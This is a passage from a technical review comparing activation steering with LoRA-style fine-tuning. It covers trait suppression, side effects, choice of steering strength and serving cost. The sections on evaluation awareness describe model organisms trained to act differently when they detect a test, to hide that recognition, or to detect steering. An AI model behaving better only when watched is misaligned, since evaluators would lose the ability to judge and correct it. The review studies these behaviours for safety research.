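General ability hardly changed in these runs, but the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests did change. The hallucination vector cut the rate at which the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model complied with harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4%, a far larger effect than it had on hallucination. Much of this drop may have come from undoing damage caused by the fine-tuning data. The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, and their direction varied between safety tests. A stable MMLU score is therefore not enough to show that the method is harmless.

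Tang and colleagues also report that subtracting the vector at run time reduced both traits to below 6%. However, they subtracted it from the original models, which had never trained on the trait data and showed the traits in only 4% to 34% of cases. The figure therefore can't be compared with the results for preventative steering.

Adding a vector only during training can also help a model learn. Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, added a vector pointing from a model's own answers towards the reference answers while training a rank-8 adapter. Accuracy on school mathematics rose from 59.1% to 62.9% in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and adding the vector again at test time removed the gain. The vector may have accounted for differences in style, so the adapter didn't have to learn them.

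### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked whether a steering vector could prevent this. They fine-tuned a 49-billion-parameter model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) during evaluations but not in deployment. They also taught it to treat any contact with a fictional testing company as an evaluation.

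The vector was the difference between the model's activations on prompts about evaluation and on prompts about deployment, measured before this fine-tuning. Steering towards deployment made the fine-tuned model write fewer type hints. The vector therefore reduced a behaviour that the model learned only after the vector was made, presumably because the fine-tuning built on an existing representation of being tested. The study didn't compare this with training an adapter to ignore the cues.

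Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, applied the same contrast to a different model. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation. The table shows how often the symbol appeared, in percent, on five test sets and on WildChat, a collection of real conversations:

| Prompts | No steering | Prompt: deployed | Prompt: not an evaluation | Vector towards deployment |
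|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7 | 98.3 | 0.1 | 90.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 99.9 | 97.9 | 0.5 | 79.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 63.2 | 61.0 | 0.9 | 37.9 |
| SG-Bench, jailbreaks | 19.8 | 15.7 | 0.4 | 6.8 |
| HarmBench | 5.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| WildChat | 14.8 | 7.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that vectors did worse than prompts, but this depends on the prompt. On all 14 sets of prompts they tested, the vector beat a statement that the model was deployed, which is the closer match to the vector because the vector contrasts evaluation with deployment. Telling the model that it wasn't in an evaluation worked far better than either. That prompt directly contradicts the condition the model had learned for using the symbol, and a model that didn't rely on such claims in its prompt might respond differently.

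A vector may also change the behaviour without changing whether the model recognises a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* took four steering contrasts from the published reports on Claude models and tried them in Kimi-K2.5. Only the contrast between fiction and reality transferred, and it changed harmfulness as well as awareness. If a model behaved worse under such a vector, an evaluator couldn't tell whether this was because it no longer suspected a test or because the vector had made it more harmful.

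A model could also realise it is being tested by detecting the steering vector itself. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report when a steering vector was present, and the best model detected up to 95.5% of vectors for concepts outside its training, with no false alarms. These models were no better at resisting the vectors, and in some tests they were easier to steer. The study doesn't show that models detect steering without such training, but evaluators can't assume that a vector goes unnoticed.

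### Removed or only hidden?

Subtracting a steering vector at run time suppresses a behaviour without removing it from the weights. An operator who wants the behaviour back can stop subtracting the vector, but so can anyone else who controls how the model runs.

Training changes the weights, but that doesn't guarantee that a behaviour is removed, as the password-locked models showed. Donnelly and colleagues also trained a model to stop mentioning evaluations in its reasoning. On MMLU, its remarks about test questions fell from 34.5% to 17.0% of cases, but it still produced the § symbol 99.7% of the time. This shows that training can suppress the visible signs of a behaviour much more than the recognition behind them, though not what ordinary training would do, because they deliberately trained the model to keep the symbol.

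The case that preventative steering removes a trait is stronger, because weights can't retain a trait they never learned. But the evidence is incomplete. Chen and Arditi, and Tang and colleagues, measured the trait in new answers but didn't test how quickly a little more training would bring it back. Grant and colleagues found that much of the evil that remained after preventative steering disappeared when the system prompt at evaluation differed from the one in training. An evaluator who used only the new prompt would have concluded that the trait was almost gone, even though the model still showed it under the training prompt.

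## Side effects, choice of strength, and cost

A larger steering strength usually brings out more of the wanted behaviour, but only up to a point, and it costs more of the model's other abilities. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-2-70B-Chat towards refusing harmful requests written to get past its safety training. They also measured its average accuracy on tests of common sense, arithmetic and programming:

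| Strength | Harmful requests refused | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unmodified) | 66.6% | 51.8% |
| 0.5 | 74.3% | 50.4% |
| 1.0 | 78.9% | 48.1% |
| 1.5 | 79.4% | 37.9% |
| 2.0 | 57.7% | 23.0% |

Raising the steering strength from 1.0 to 1.5 increased refusals by half a point and reduced accuracy by ten points. At 2.0, the model refused less often than it did without steering, presumably because much of its output no longer made sense.

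This pattern would be expected if training has left the model about as accurate as any small constant push could make it. A small push in either direction would then make it slightly worse, so the curve of accuracy loss is flat at zero strength. The loss at first grows in proportion to α², while the effect on the behaviour grows in proportion to α. Doubling a small strength therefore doubles the effect but quadruples the loss. The accuracy losses in the table are 1.4, 3.7, 13.9 and 28.8 points, whereas a square law starting from 1.4 would continue with 5.6, 12.6 and 22.4. The fit is rough, but it supports using the smallest strength that gives enough of the behaviour.

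A steering strength that works well in one model may not in another. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, refusals peaked at strength 0.5 with almost no loss of accuracy, but by 1.0 accuracy had fallen by 14 points. Refusals peaked over a narrower range of strengths in DREAM-7B, which writes by filling in masked tokens over many steps. They rose from 72.0% at strength 0.18 to 79.5% at 0.20, then fell to 42.0% at 0.22. Even at 0.18, accuracy had dropped from 33.8% to 4.6%, so no strength in this single run was usable.

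### How exact a trained vector must be

Gröger and colleagues measured how far they could change a trained shift adapter before it stopped working. They tested nine behaviours in 18 models, scaling the adapter's vectors up and down and rotating them away from their trained direction. The table gives the limits for a typical behaviour. The last row covers only the four traits, such as answering in French.

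| Change to the trained vectors | Keeps at least 90% of the gain | Keeps at least half |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 0.80 to 1.34 times | 0.61 to 1.86 times |
| Rotation | up to 34° | up to 50° |
| Rotation towards another trait | up to 13° | up to 26° |

The first two rows are closely related. A vector rotated by 34° keeps cos 34° = 0.83 of its length along the trained direction, and one rotated by 50° keeps 0.64. These values are close to the lower limits for scaling, 0.80 and 0.61. Most of the loss from rotation may therefore come from the smaller component along the trained direction, with the perpendicular component having little effect.

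A steering vector rotated 13° towards another trait keeps 97% of its push in the original direction, so the harm must come from the part that points towards the other trait. An error in a vector's direction does much more harm if it points towards another behaviour.

The scaling limits also suggest how finely to search for a strength. The upper end of the 90% range is about 1.7 times the lower end, so a search that multiplies the strength by 1.6 at each step would land in the range for a typical behaviour, while one that doubles it could skip the range. But the limits are for trained vectors and are based only on the target behaviour. A strength within them might still damage other abilities, and some extracted vectors hardly work at any strength.

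### When one strength doesn't fit every input

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keep an extracted direction but let its strength depend on the text:

h' = h + (c·h + c₀)d

Here d is a unit vector from a probe, and training sets only the vector c and the number c₀. If c is zero, this is ordinary steering at strength c₀. Otherwise, it is a rank-1 adapter with a bias and a fixed output direction.

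The study compared this method with fixed-strength steering, LoRA and a form of ReFT on 11 tasks, in four models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The tasks included solving mathematics problems step by step, translating, and making text more positive, all without an instruction to do so. The adapters had rank 1, and the LoRA modified one matrix in each layer. The table shows accuracy averaged over the tasks and models, for different numbers of example replies:

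| Method | 10 examples | 100 examples | 450 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength | 66.2 | – | – |
| Contextual strength | 79.3 | 82.7 | 83.9 |
| LoRA | 68.8 | 85.0 | 81.2 |
| ReFT | 68.3 | 82.3 | 82.4 |

Contextual steering did much better than LoRA with ten examples, but LoRA was slightly better with 100. LoRA then got worse in all four models as the number of examples rose to 450, which suggests that its training settings didn't suit the larger dataset. The two steering methods also had the advantage of extra data, since the probe was trained on 50 to 200 labelled prompts that weren't in the adapters' training data.

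Varying the strength helped most on the more complex tasks. It raised accuracy on step-by-step mathematics from 42% to 76%, but made almost no difference to positive sentiment (86.0% and 87.5%). Using a different strength at each layer doesn't explain the improvement, because average accuracy was only 48.8% when Hsu and colleagues trained a separate fixed strength for every layer on the same examples.

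A fixed strength also can't steer different parts of one reply in opposite directions. In another test, the models had to return a structured record containing a negative rewrite of a document, a positive rewrite and an exact copy. Contextual steering produced all three correctly with a single direction per layer. Fixed strengths improved one rewrite but made the other worse, and some strengths large enough to change the sentiment broke the required format.

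Contextual steering's success is weak evidence that the direction represents the behaviour, because contextual strengths along a random direction averaged 61.9%, not far below the 66.2% for a fixed strength along the probe's direction.

### Damage to other abilities

Hsu and colleagues also steered each model towards one task and tested it on all 11. Their published averages include the target task, so a large gain there can hide losses on the others. The table uses their results for individual tasks to show accuracy on the target, followed by the average change on the other ten tasks in percentage points. Both figures are averages over the four models.

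| Target | Fixed strength | Contextual strength | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step mathematics | 42%, −8 | 76%, −3 | 77%, −3 | 79%, −7 |
| Refusing unsafe requests | 95%, −9 | 95%, −18 | 96%, −26 | 97%, −34 |
| Answering requests it would normally refuse | 62%, −8 | 80%, −17 | 1%, −64 | 0%, −58 |

The second row is the fairest comparison because all four methods reached about the same accuracy on the target. In that row, fixed-strength steering did the least damage and the adapters did much more. Some of the loss may be appropriate, since a model that refuses unsafe requests might also decline to summarise adult text. On mathematics, LoRA did no more damage than contextual steering, while fixed-strength steering did worse on both measures.

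In the third row, the adapters did enormous damage without producing the behaviour, scoring below the unmodified models' average of 9%. Training on ten examples had probably broken these models, and raising the rank to 4 or 8 didn't fix the problem. The study tested for damage only after training on ten examples, although LoRA's accuracy on its targets improved greatly with 100. Each test also used only 50 prompts per task. The results are good evidence that adapters are riskier than vectors when trained on very little data, but they don't show whether this is still true with more data.

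Sun and colleagues found the opposite problem with a rank-1 LoRA, which hardly changed the models when trained on small sets of examples of refusal, truthful answers or short reasoning. It therefore had few side effects but also little benefit. Full fine-tuning on the same sets increased refusals but often cut accuracy sharply, especially in Mistral-7B, because the model also refused harmless requests. It modestly improved truthfulness, with a noticeable loss of accuracy. For shorter reasoning, it did about as well as steering.

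The training data put fine-tuning at a disadvantage. It contained only examples of the target behaviour, so the models trained to refuse saw only refusals, whereas the steering vector came from the difference between refusals and helpful answers. Sun and colleagues attribute the weak effect of their LoRA to limited capacity, but Hsu and colleagues' rank-1 adapters modified fewer matrices per layer and reached 96% on refusal. A low learning rate or too little training seems a more likely explanation.

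#### Steering only the relevant components

Sun and colleagues' own method tries to limit damage by changing only the parts of the model that already contribute to the behaviour. It turns a steering vector into a rank-1 weight change for individual attention heads and feed-forward neurons, without any training:

ΔW = λvkᵀ

Here v is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and k is the unit vector in the direction of Wᵀv. For an input x, k·x is proportional to v·(Wx), so the edit strengthens or weakens whatever the component was already writing along v. The size of the edit depends on g, the cosine similarity between v and the component's average output:

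λ = sign(g) max(|g| − ρs, 0) / [ρ(1 − s)]

The constants ρ and s control the total amount of editing and how many components it affects. With ρ = 0.4 and s = 0.5, a component with g = 0.3 gets λ = 0.5, one with g = −0.4 gets λ = −1, and one with g = 0.1 stays unchanged.

On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the edited model refused 66% of harmless but borderline requests, about the same as a model steered at strength 0.5, but it refused 88% of harmful requests, compared with 61% for the steered model. However, on the 70-billion-parameter model, the edits raised refusals to 97.0% but lowered average accuracy from 51.8% to 35.7%. The editing method was also tuned more, with 125 combinations of settings in its first search alone, while the steering comparison varied only the strength.

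### Activations that no prompt produces

Steering may cause this damage by putting a model into states that ordinary text never produces. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that a steered activation almost never equals any activation that a prompt would produce in the unsteered model.

A model has a finite vocabulary and a limited input length, so there are finitely many possible prompts. At a given layer, they produce finitely many activations, which are scattered points in a continuous space. By analogy, if prompts could produce only whole numbers, adding a random number between 0 and 1 to one of them would give another whole number with probability zero.

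A difference of means depends on the same weights as the activations it changes, so it isn't random. The proof therefore treats the squared distance between a steered activation and a prompt's activation as a function of the weights. Under the paper's assumptions, this function is smooth enough that it must be zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. A single set of weights with a nonzero distance rules out the first case. Randomly initialised weights then have probability zero of making the two activations equal, and Mishra and colleagues use earlier work to extend this to trained models. They also prove that a vector designed to match a prompt's activation at one position will almost surely fail to match it at the next.

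The result was tested on three models of up to about a billion parameters. At each position, a program tried every token in the vocabulary and compared the resulting activation with the recorded one. This recovered the original prompt from unsteered activations, but found no match for steered ones, even at the first token. In one model, a prompt with many worked examples produced behaviour similar to that produced by steering but moved the activations further from the steered ones, so similar behaviour can come from different internal states.

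An evaluator who brings out a behaviour by steering hasn't shown that a user could reach the same internal state with a prompt. But the theorem doesn't rule out a prompt that brings out the same behaviour, because many different activations lead to the same next token.

The theorem also doesn't show that steered activations are far from normal ones. In the whole-number example, 3.0001 is unreachable but almost equal to 3. The proof applies even to a vector too weak to change any output, so it can't explain why strong steering does damage and weak steering doesn't. The damage depends on how far the activations move, and Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. The result isn't a reason to prefer adapters either, since almost any small change to the weights should also produce activations outside the finite set. The proof doesn't cover the rounding that computers apply to activations,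 although a test on a model with 4-bit weights also found no matches.

### Parameters, examples and tuning

Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers and a residual stream of 1,536 numbers, so a shift adapter has 28 × 1,536 = 43,008 parameters. The rank-8 LoRA that Gröger and colleagues trained on the same model has 9.2 million, about 214 times as many. At 16 bits per number, the shift adapter is 86 kilobytes and the LoRA about 18 megabytes. A rank-1 LoRA did almost as well in their tests with 1.2 million parameters, about 28 times as many as the shift adapter. Both types are tiny compared with the 3-gigabyte model, so the difference matters mainly to an operator who stores separate versions for thousands of customers.

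Parameter count is a poor guide to how much computation training needs. A shift adapter has fewer parameters than a LoRA, which saves some memory, but training either one runs the whole model forwards and backwards at each step, so most of the computation remains.

Extracting a vector needs no backward passes, but searching for a good strength can take much longer than learning one through training. Hsu and colleagues spent an average of 3,623 seconds per task searching for a fixed strength on Qwen2.5-7B, and 168 seconds training the contextual strengths. On Llama-3.1-70B, the times were 10,604 and 218 seconds. To test each strength in the search, the model had to generate complete replies one token at a time, while a training step processes a whole example at once. These times exclude finding the direction, and the comparison doesn't include LoRA.

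Judging the replies adds to the work. AXBENCH's search over 14 strengths and ten instructions produces 140 replies per concept, each with three ratings. For 500 concepts, that is 210,000 ratings for one method at one layer. Vectors trained on the model's output still need a search. The RePS study used 72 to 168 tuning runs for each combination of method and objective.

The methods also need different kinds of data. A probe or a difference of means needs examples sorted into two groups, while fine-tuning needs complete replies, which usually take more work to write. Comparisons that count only one kind of data can make a method look more efficient than it is. For example, they could leave out the 4,000 ordinary examples that SKOP needed to protect general ability.

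An extracted direction can also be used to detect a concept, which avoids having to build a separate detector. In Hsu and colleagues' tests, a classifier using only an activation's position along the probe's direction recognised the target concept with 93% to 97% accuracy, averaged over layers. The directions LoRA learned gave 70% to 74%, only a little better than random directions.

### Running the modified model

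A LoRA merged into the weights doesn't slow the model down, which Sun and colleagues list as an advantage over steering. Steering inserts an extra operation, which can complicate fast serving software because such software often assumes a fixed sequence of operations. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that more engineering could reduce this problem. Their comparison is qualitative, and they are proposing an alternative to steering.

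Neither method adds much arithmetic. For each token, a shift adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B performs 43,008 additions and an unmerged rank-8 LoRA performs about 9.2 million multiplications, compared with roughly 1.5 billion multiplications for the model itself. Any large slowdown would therefore come from moving data and launching extra operations, which depends on the software and hardware.

Storing a constant vector as a bias would avoid the separate operation, but the serving software would have to support biases that most current models lack. Contextual steering can't be merged this way, because its strength depends on the whole residual stream, including the part that bypasses the layer's matrices.

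Merging is less convenient for an operator who serves many customers, because the operator must either keep a separate copy of the changed weights for each adapter or swap adapters between requests. With unmerged adapters or steering vectors, all requests can share one copy of the model, and each can use its own adapter or vector. Vectors are the simplest to batch, because the program only has to add a different vector for each request, whose strength it can also vary.

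Both methods require access to the model's internals, so a customer who can only send text can't add a vector or load an adapter. However, a company could offer fine-tuning as a service without revealing weights or activations, and could offer steering the same way by letting customers choose from a list of vectors and strengths.

Both methods are easy to switch off, but subtracting a merged adapter may leave small rounding errors in the weights, so an operator who needs the exact original model should keep a copy.
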